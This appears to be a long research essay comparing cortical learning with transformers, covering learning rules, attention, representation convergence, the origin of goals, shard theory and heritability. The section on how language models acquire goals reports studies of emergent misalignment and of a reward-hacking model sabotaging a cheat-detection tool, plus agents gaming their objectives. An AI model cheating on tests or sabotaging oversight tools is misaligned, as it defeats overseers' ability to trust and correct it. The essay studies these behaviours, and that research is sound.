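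This helps Zhu's argument, which requires only that general learners exist, but it weakens any argument that the cortex must resemble a transformer because both are general. In 2020 Byrnes told Zhu that he thought the neocortex and artificial networks were both general, but that he had reached each conclusion independently and considered the algorithms quite different. He thought the main difference was that the neocortex searches many possible models of the world for one that fits its input, while popular networks either do not do this or do it only as an extra.

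### How an error reaches the right synapse

The best-known difference is in how the two learn from mistakes. Consider a chain with one input x, one hidden cell h = w₁x and one output o = w₂h. If the correct output is y and the loss is ½(y − o)², gradient descent changes the first weight by

Δw₁ = η(y − o)w₂x

where η is again the speed of learning. The signal x is present at the first synapse, but the error y − o arises further along the chain, and w₂ is the strength of a different synapse. A computer can look up both. A biological synapse has to rely on signals that reach it, and nerve fibres normally carry signals in one direction, so the brain would need a return path with matching strengths.

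For this reason among others, Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that real brains are "highly unlikely" to use backpropagation. In his exchange with Zhu, Byrnes thought this view was about as close to a consensus as the study of brain systems gets.

O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, disagrees. Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, argues that the cortex approximates backpropagation by comparing its own activity at two moments about a tenth of a second apart. In the first, the cells represent a prediction, and in the second, they represent what actually happened. One form of the rule is

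Δw₁ = ηx(h⁺ − h⁻)

where h⁻ is the hidden cell's activity during the prediction and h⁺ its activity after the outcome arrives. Suppose the output cell also sends signals back to the hidden cell with strength w₂. When the output changes from the prediction o to the correct value y, the hidden cell's activity changes by about w₂(y − o). Putting this into the rule gives ηxw₂(y − o), the same change that backpropagation requires, and the synapse has used only the activity of the two cells it joins. The approximation depends on the forward and return connections having similar strengths.

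O'Reilly thinks much of this comparison involves the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus connected to many areas of cortex. Many fairly weak fibres from the cortex bring it a prediction. A few very strong fibres from lower cortical areas fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds, briefly replacing the prediction with the outcome. The pulvinar sends both patterns back to the cortex, one after the other, so no cell has to calculate the error.

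The newest evidence is a 2026 experiment in which Jang and colleagues stimulated the neurons on both sides of a synapse in a laboratory preparation. Both neurons fired at one rate for 100 milliseconds, then at the same rate or a different one for another 100. After ten repetitions, synapses were stronger if the rate had risen from 25 to 50 pulses a second, and weaker if it had fallen from 50 to 25. Steady rates of 25 or 50 caused no net change. This is hard to reconcile with the common idea that cells firing together always strengthen their connection, because the steady rate of 50 involved the most activity.

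The experiment supports O'Reilly's rule for the synapse, but it did not test whether the living cortex delivers a prediction and then an outcome at the right times. His wider argument also relies on the success of artificial networks. He requires any theory of the cortex to approximate an algorithm that is known to scale to human-level intelligence, and says that only backpropagation qualifies. That is a sensible way to choose a hypothesis, but because he used the networks to choose it, its resemblance to them is not independent evidence that brains and networks learn alike. His requirement would also exclude the correct theory if the cortex uses an algorithm engineers have not discovered.

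A year after his exchange with Zhu, Byrnes added that reading O'Reilly had persuaded him that learning from errors is part of what the neocortex does. He was open to errors travelling up one or perhaps two levels of the cortical hierarchy, but was unsure about more. Zhu favours predictive coding, which needs separate cells to represent the errors. O'Reilly thinks the cortex is too densely interconnected for that separation to be likely. So people who agree that the cortex learns by predicting can still disagree about the algorithm.

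### Predicting anything from anything

Even with the same learning rule, cortex and language models might learn to make different kinds of predictions. Marblestone suggested to Patel that an area of cortex, unlike a next-token predictor, might be able to predict any part of its input from any other part. It could infer a sight from a sound or the reverse, or the missing middle of a sequence from its beginning and end.

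His example was "the quick brown fox", then two blanks, then "the lazy dog". A next-token predictor contains the information needed to fill the blanks, since multiplying its predictions together gives the probability of any complete sentence. If a and c are the words before and after a single blank, the probability of b in the middle is

p(b | a, c) = p(b | a) p(c | a, b) / Σ p(b′ | a) p(c | a, b′)

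where the sum runs over every token b′ that could fill the blank. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and two blanks, the sum has 2.5 billion terms. In practice a large model can learn a shortcut, and Marblestone acknowledged that language models pick up such skills from context, although prediction in one direction is what their training directly rewards.

Engineers also train networks to fill in blanks. Marblestone worries that a network trained on blanks in the centre of an image may not be able to fill one on the left. If each of 20 variables can be given, asked about or ignored, there are 3²⁰ possible arrangements, or about 3.5 billion, too many for training to cover one by one. A system that works out each answer when asked, by searching for causes that would explain the given values, does not need training on every arrangement. But searching takes time, so a learned shortcut is attractive.

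Patel asked why engineers could not train a model to predict every token from every other, and Marblestone replied that this might be the way to do it. The contrast is therefore between the cortex, as Marblestone imagines it, and next-token prediction, today's most common training objective. It might not apply to every network engineers could build.

### Lifelong learning and the amount of data

The weights of a deployed language model normally stay fixed while people use it. If engineers resume training on new material alone, the model can lose what it learned before. Animals keep learning throughout life, usually without losing their earlier skills. In-context learning, which Chinchilla seems to have used on pixels, does not give a model this ability, because its effects disappear when the sequence ends.

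O'Reilly describes a type of rapid learning in the hippocampus. A strong signal to one part of a cell opens a window of several seconds in which some of its other connections can change, and the changes seem to be temporary. Researchers have recently found a similar mechanism in the output cells of the neocortex. If the cortex combines this with the slower learning that O'Reilly attributes to it, even a single area has more than one learning rule. Different areas could still share the same set of rules, but "one learning algorithm" would be a misleading name for that set.

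The difference in data between brains and networks is easier to measure. In 2021 the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio told Quanta Magazine that brains "generalize and learn better and faster" than the best AI systems. Children hear about 100 million words by their early teens, and Tong and colleagues trained their research networks on text several thousand times as long.

Recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by children allow a closer comparison. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from one child, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A fairly general method can therefore learn some links between words and things from a small fraction of one child's experience. But matching common nouns to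 pictures is only a small part of what a two-year-old can do with language.

BabyView, a larger collection since expanded to 868 hours, covers children from six months to three years old. Its creators trained separate networks on the video and the speech, then tested them on tasks including grammar, recognising objects and judging depth. The networks improved with more data but still performed worse than networks trained on collections prepared for machine learning, and the gap was largest for vision. At 12 waking hours a day, 868 hours is only about ten weeks of experience, so a three-year-old has seen far more than these networks.

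These comparisons do not isolate the learning algorithm. A child chooses where to look, handles objects and sees what happens, while a network is given the resulting video. Children may also begin with useful inductive biases. Marblestone mentioned a project, based on neuroscientist Doris Tsao's work, that aims to reduce the training a vision system needs by building in assumptions, such as that surfaces bound objects and can hide one another. The cortex could therefore need less data even if its learning rule is much like a network's, or it could have a better rule that explains only part of its advantage.

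### Attention in the layers of the cortex

Attention is the distinctive step in a transformer, and some neuroscientists have looked for it in the cortex. *The neuroscience of transformers* (König and Negrello, 2026) proposes that each cortical column, a small vertical group of cells running through the cortex's layers, corresponds to a token. In this scheme, the values travel from layer 4 to the layers above it, the queries arrive in the top layer as feedback from other areas, and the keys travel sideways between columns. A cell would match queries with keys by letting one input amplify or reduce the effect of another, which neurons are known to do.

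In 2025, Arno Granier and Walter Senn proposed a different arrangement, in which cells in the upper layers control how strongly cells in the deeper layers contribute. They showed mathematically how to connect cortex and thalamus so that the result is equivalent to attention. Transformers usually run several attention calculations, called heads, side by side. Granier and Senn compare a head to a whole cortical area, while König and Negrello compare it to a group of cells within one column.

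These proposals show that cortical tissue could perform something like attention, but not that it does. Two teams easily found different matches, which suggests that the anatomy can be matched to attention in many ways. König and Negrello call their mapping speculative and list many differences between the cortex and transformers. The cortex runs in continuous loops with feedback from higher areas, while a standard transformer passes each input through its blocks once. The input largely determines the activity inside a transformer. In the cortex, signals from the thalamus may arrive through only 10 to 15 per cent of the synapses on the cells that receive them, and most of the rest come from other cortical cells.

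Even a correct mapping would mostly concern architecture, so it would support Mountcastle's idea of a common operation more than Ng's idea of a common learning algorithm. König and Negrello predict what different layers do and how context changes a cell's response, so experiments could at least test whether this part of the comparison is more than a metaphor.

### Networks that converge

Artificial networks trained on different modalities can also come to resemble each other. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' internal representations converge as the networks improve, because pictures and text are both products of the same world. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

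To test it, they took pictures with matching captions and gave the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language model. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that the vision network represented most similarly. They then listed the ten captions that the language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption. The score was the average share of the ten pictures whose captions were on the second list. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, even though they had not been trained on images.

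The highest scores were about 0.16, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. With about 1,000 pictures, chance would give roughly 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the shortfall was noise or a major difference between the networks.

In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it, since larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. After they corrected for this, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. Items still tended to have the same close neighbours in networks for different modalities, but the distances between them did not match. That leaves a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which a picture network and a text network both place cats near dogs but may arrange everything else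 differently.

Whichever version is right, most of these networks learned by gradient descent, so their agreement is little evidence of what would happen with a different learning rule. Saxe and colleagues varied the algorithm and still got similar receptive fields. Both results fit Cannell's more modest conclusion about the importance of the data. A cortex and a network that learned from the same scenes could therefore develop similar representations by quite different procedures.

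## Whether a general learner shows where goals come from

A cortex and a network with similar representations could still use them for very different purposes. Finding patterns does not by itself favour any outcome. The last step of the inference from networks to the brain is to conclude from this that a general cortex must get its goals from elsewhere. But it does not follow that every general learner has external goals, or that a learner with external goals is general.

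### Four combinations

A learner is general here if it can handle many modalities. Its goals are external if another part of the same brain or machine supplies the signals that mark outcomes as good or bad. Each property can occur with or without the other.

| | External goals | Built-in goals |
|---|---|---|
| General | A transformer that controls a robot using a camera and microphone, and learns from rewards that a separate program calculates | A robot with the same sensors that seeks out whatever it predicts worst |
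| Specialised | AlphaGo Zero's network, which reads only Go boards and learns from the results of games | The circuit in a mouse's brainstem that detects birds and makes the mouse run |

The curious robot compares its sensor readings with its network's predictions and goes where it predicts the largest errors. This goal depends only on the learner's own errors, so it works equally well for sight and sound. An engineer still had to choose curiosity, just as evolution had to produce the mouse's circuit. If "external" included the engineer and evolution, every goal in the table would be external and the last step would be trivially true. That step is informative only as a claim about which part of the brain supplies the signals.

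Byrnes's remark about 50,000 learning algorithms shows that his division of the brain does not depend on the cortex being uniform. A cortex with that many algorithms would be extremely specialised, but it could still learn from scratch and receive rewards from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Conversely, the areas of a uniform cortex could all have the same built-in goal, such as curiosity.

The premise that the cortex learns from scratch better supports the claim that goals come from outside it. A cortex that learns from scratch cannot produce useful signals at birth, so it cannot already recognise food and mark it as good. Prediction errors do not show what is nourishing, so if the animal comes to seek food, another part of its brain must have marked food as good. This argument works if the premise is true, but Makin and Krakauer reject the premise, and general networks support it only through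 Byrnes's disputed inference from uniformity.

### One architecture and three objectives

The networks do show that an architecture does not determine the objective it is trained on. Engineers first trained GPT-2 to predict the next word. Researchers at OpenAI later fine-tuned it with rewards based on people's preferences, and Luo and Shen trained it to classify photographs.

Let θ stand for the network's weights, and ∇ log p(x) for the direction in which to change them to make the output x more probable. For both prediction and classification, gradient descent makes the change

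Δθ = η ∇ log p(x)

where η is again the speed of learning and x is the word that actually came next, or the correct label. The simplest way to learn from reward uses

Δθ = η R ∇ log p(y)

where y is an output the network produced itself and R is the reward for it. A positive reward makes y more probable and a negative one makes it less so. Learning from reward is part of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and repeats what works.

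The formulas look alike but use different information. In prediction, a person has already written x, and the network is trained to produce it without trying other outputs. In learning from reward, the network has to produce y before y can be scored.

The attention step is the same in all three cases, so nobody could tell what a transformer was for from its design alone. Someone who knew the cortex's complete architecture might likewise not know its objectives. This agrees with Marblestone's view that training signals are a separate ingredient, but it gives no reason to look for them in the hypothalamus.

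### Objectives and goals

A training objective is a number that determines how a learner's weights change. A goal here means an outcome that the trained system tends to bring about even when circumstances vary. A system's goal can differ from what its training objective rewarded.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the player runs to the right to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, and the agent was rewarded for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles skillfully, but it had learned a goal that matched the reward only in the training levels.

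Sometimes the objective itself is wrong. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes recalls a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. The program satisfied its objective, but the programmer had wanted it to play well. A better objective would not have helped the agent with the coin, because its reward already described what the researchers wanted.

Brains have the same gap between reward and goal. Discussing the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller's essay *The heritability of human values* (2022), Byrnes lists a brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani among thousands of things he likes. He does not think there is a gene for each. Genes that affect taste help explain why he likes the chocolate, and genes that affect his sense of beauty may help explain why he likes the river, but he would probably like the river a bit more if he had had his first kiss there.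 He guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing an adult's desires would take millions or billions.

So even if all the rewards come from outside the cortex, most of what an adult wants could exist only as learned connections inside the learning subsystem. The question of where goals come from therefore has different answers for the signals that trained a person and for what that person now wants.

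### How language models acquire goals

In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict text, much of it by or about people who want things. Representing what the writer wants helps the model predict the end of a complaint or a love letter, and a model that can continue such a text will write as if it wanted the same thing. It can do this before any training that uses rewards to give it goals.

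Engineers then fine-tune the model on examples of a helpful assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions supply the reward R. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program supplies R by checking whether a math answer is correct or code passes its tests. All these stages usually change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and the finished model does not include the network or program that supplied the rewards.

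Byrnes thinks pretraining accounts for about 99 per cent of what a current model can do. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he illustrates this by guessing how likely a model is at each stage to prove a difficult theorem correctly. The last column converts each increase into bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability.

| Stage | Byrnes's guess | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
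| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After human feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After verifiable rewards | 30% | 4.9 |

On these figures, pretraining supplies about 95 per cent of the total, which is close to his claim, although the result depends heavily on an invented starting point. But the calculation is only about skill. The later stages make the proof 300 times more likely, and a change that large could easily make a rare behaviour the usual one. Pretraining could therefore supply nearly all of a model's abilities while a small amount of later training determined the goals they were used for.

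Experiments with narrow fine-tuning suggest that this can happen. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. On a broader set of non-programming questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The paper, which *Nature* published in January 2026, reports rates as high as 50 per cent for some models.

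The most revealing control used the same flawed code, but users asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. The broad change in behaviour almost disappeared. The network learned to produce the same code under the same loss, but it generalised differently depending on what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern with reward in November 2025. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable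 reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated.

These results fit Byrnes's description of later training as favouring some patterns from pretraining over others. In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Miles Wang found further support in models that had become misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening this pattern produced more misaligned answers, and fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour. The models seem to have adopted a kind of character they could already imitate. However, most answers from Betley's model remained normal, so the experiments are better evidence of a shift in tendencies than of a single, stable goal.

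### Signals that continue throughout life

In Byrnes's account of the brain, learning to write bad code would change the cortex but not the circuits that make food rewarding, which would keep sending signals for the rest of the person's life. Emigrants who have to learn an entirely new cuisine still get hungry, and hunger and its relief help them acquire the new tastes.

The signals can also change. In the discussion of Miller's essay, Byrnes says that the innate reward function differs between stages of life, since sex drive rises at puberty through development, not learning. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he mentions a hypothalamic circuit that raises a rat's baseline appetite for salt after repeated, dangerous shortages.

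A deployed language model normally has nothing equivalent, because its weights stay fixed between training sessions. This may change. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfactory solution in 2026. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that no model will acquire this ability by imitation. He says that if engineers add a program that keeps gathering data and running gradient descent, the continual learning comes from that program.

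Continual learning would not by itself give a model a steering subsystem either. A model that kept training on each day's new text for years would have up-to-date knowledge, but its training signal would still be its error in predicting words. It would be more like the brain Byrnes describes if a separate part evaluated the consequences of the model's actions and kept sending rewards.

### Whether language models are a good guide

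Byrnes thinks the comparison with brains fails mainly because pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior". Training a model on text in which a person wrote "a" makes the model more likely to write "a" itself. When a child hears someone speak, her brain may learn to predict the sound, but that prediction doesn't give her the motor commands her mouth needs to make it.

Byrnes believes people imitate each other because they want to, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward. Watching someone skateboard teaches you what it looks like whether you admire or despise them, but you are more likely to want to take it up if you admire them and less likely if you despise them.

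In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Byrnes attributes these attitudes to innate social drives, which produce compassion, spite and the wish to copy the popular children at school. A brain-like AI would lack such drives unless engineers wrote a reward function that supplied them. Byrnes therefore expects lessons from today's fairly agreeable models to transfer badly to such an AI, which he thinks would by default learn how people behave without caring about them. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he contrasts this view with that of a larger, less pessimistic group, who treat a ruthless superintelligence as an odd hypothetical or as the result of carelessness or a competitive race.

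In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Shapira suggested that current AI might already be surprisingly brain-like. He said coding agents had become good enough that he hardly looked at his own code, and that they still stopped and waited for instructions when they finished a task. Byrnes conceded that he would probably have been surprised by how much language models could do, and withdrew the word "plateau". He still distinguishes what a system can do from the algorithms it uses to do it, and expects language models to keep struggling with anything unlike their training data.

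That distinction answers the point about ability but not every objection. A reader of the same post suggested that reinforcement learning might produce systems that plan towards human-like goals, because it starts from a model trained to imitate people. The narrow fine-tuning experiments give this suggestion some support, since they show that later training works with characters already in the model, but they also show that it can bring out the wrong character. Byrnes accepts that training with verifiable rewards makes language models less purely imitative, and he expects more of it to make them worse-behaved. MacDiarmid's result is consistent with that expectation, although a single sentence of instruction prevented most of the damage.

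Some researchers also doubt that AI needs to become more like the brain. Marblestone notes in an Asterisk essay that many expect large enough language models to manage without continual learning or an explicit, built-in model of the world. If they are right, he says, people who work on AI safety can learn little from Byrnes's theory of the brain, though the theory could still be correct.

Pretraining is a poor model of how goals arise in the cortex in one respect that is hard to fix. The people who wrote the training text already had goals, which steering subsystems had shaped if Byrnes is right. A language model can copy the results without having such a subsystem, but the first person to want something had nobody to copy. The model's human-like behaviour therefore does not show that a cortex could develop human goals without rewards.

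Language models may be a better guide to how the cortex acquires knowledge. Pretraining consists of learning from prediction errors, which is how Byrnes thinks most cortical areas outside the frontal lobe learn. A comparison limited to those areas does not require the model's output to work like human action.

### Values that form inside the learner

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, puts more weight on what happens inside the learner. They assume that most of the brain's circuits start out largely random and that genes supply only fairly crude rewards. On their account, human values then form as "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular situations.

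CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes a person seeing a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard, which favours plans that involve friends when friends are relevant. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), applies the same reasoning to artificial networks that learn from reward, and aims to explain how the pattern of rewards relates to the values a learner acquires.

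The theory explains why people do not seek as much reward as possible. Someone who has never taken cocaine may refuse it because it would be so rewarding. The refusal makes sense if earlier rewards have led that person to value family or work, and they now judge the plan of taking the drug by those values. Filan (2023) introduced an interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI would likewise have a "mishmash of contextually activated desires" or would ruthlessly optimise for one thing.

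Shard theory is less of a rival to Byrnes's account than its vocabulary suggests. One participant in the discussion of Miller's essay called it "mostly a sexy name" for Byrnes's picture of drives, with added claims about shards as agents and about AI. One of the theory's developers replied that it owed an enormous amount to Byrnes and that he knew of no disagreement with Byrnes about neuroscience. He added that most shards optimise only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does. Byrnes has complained that the theory uses "values" for what he would call desires. In both accounts, rewards from outside the cortex shape goals inside it, and the main difference is whether the focus is on the rewards or the goals.

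### Heritability and inherited rewards

Miller argued that shard theory leaves too little to the genes. His evidence was heritability, the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for:

h² = variance due to genes / total variance

Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. A simple estimate is twice the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. If identical twins' political views correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, heritability is about 0.4, which is roughly Miller's figure for political values. A 2015 review of twin studies by Tinca Polderman and colleagues, covering 17,804 traits, found an average heritability of 0.49.

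Miller also pointed out that the heritability of many traits increases with age. For general intelligence, it rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to 80 per cent in adulthood. He reasoned that heritability should fall if genes only set up crude rewards before birth and experience did the rest.

Pope was surprised that anyone read shard theory as a blank-slate view. He expected genes to explain roughly half the variation in traits, including values. He said the theory is about how genes influence values, and rules out only extreme genetic determinism.

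Byrnes went further and argued that rising heritability is what inherited rewards would lead one to expect. Suppose a girl called Alice has inherited a reward function that would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but grows up without hearing any. She will not be an authoritarian child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more widely, so she is more likely to come across the ideas that suit her. (He admits he does not know what kind of reward function would have this effect.)

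A simple model, not based on data, shows how this would work. Let an attitude be V = wR + (1 − w)E, where R is an inherited tendency to find it rewarding, E is chance exposure in childhood, and w is the weight that R has gained with age. If R and E are independent and vary equally, then

h² = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

Heritability is about 6 per cent when w is 0.2, 50 per cent when w is 0.5, and 94 per cent when w is 0.8. An attitude that everyone in this model has to learn can therefore still be almost entirely heritable.

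Genes could influence goals in ways other than through inherited rewards. Cannell, who also joined the discussion, suggested that people inherit differences in how they learn, such as the strength of their curiosity or the timing of puberty, and that these small differences could have large effects later. Genes can also act through the body, as when tall people take up basketball. When Miller cited brain scans showing that genes influence the structure of the whole cortex, Byrnes replied that his account already allows for innate large-scale wiring.

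Heritability is therefore compatible with learning from scratch but isn't evidence for it, because innate modules that varied between people would also produce heritable differences. Heritability also measures only differences between people. Genes give nearly everyone two legs, but most of the variation in the number of legs comes from accidents, so the heritability of leg number is low. Similarly, a value that all humans shared for genetic reasons could have a heritability of zero.

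The harder disagreement is about what genes can build. Pope and Turner extend Byrnes's point about the unpredictable location of learned patterns to the fear of death, which they think the genome cannot wire directly to the cells that represent death. Miller answered that genes don't have to locate the concept in an adult brain. They only have to guide growth in a typical environment so that a useful adaptation results, as they do for lungs and hands through processes nobody fully understands. He also mentioned jumping spiders, whose extra eyes help them spot predators behind them. In his view, such eyes build in a fear of death just as much as any circuit could.

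Turner agreed that evolution has made people avoid danger. He denied only that evolution could specify a circuit that is active if and only if someone is thinking about death. He asked what evidence would look different if it could. The example of the spider's eyes does not settle this, because detecting a predator is much simpler than understanding mortality. But Miller's general point weakens any argument that a learned value cannot also be an adaptation. If every normal childhood includes the experiences needed to learn a value, an adaptation can depend on them, and the value will develop as dependably as if the genes had specified it directly.

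Longitudinal twin studies could help test Byrnes's explanation. If inherited rewards produce heritable political attitudes, genetic differences should affect what children like and dislike before they affect what they believe, and the early differences should predict the later ones. If the attitudes became heritable without these early differences, inherited rewards would be a poor explanation.
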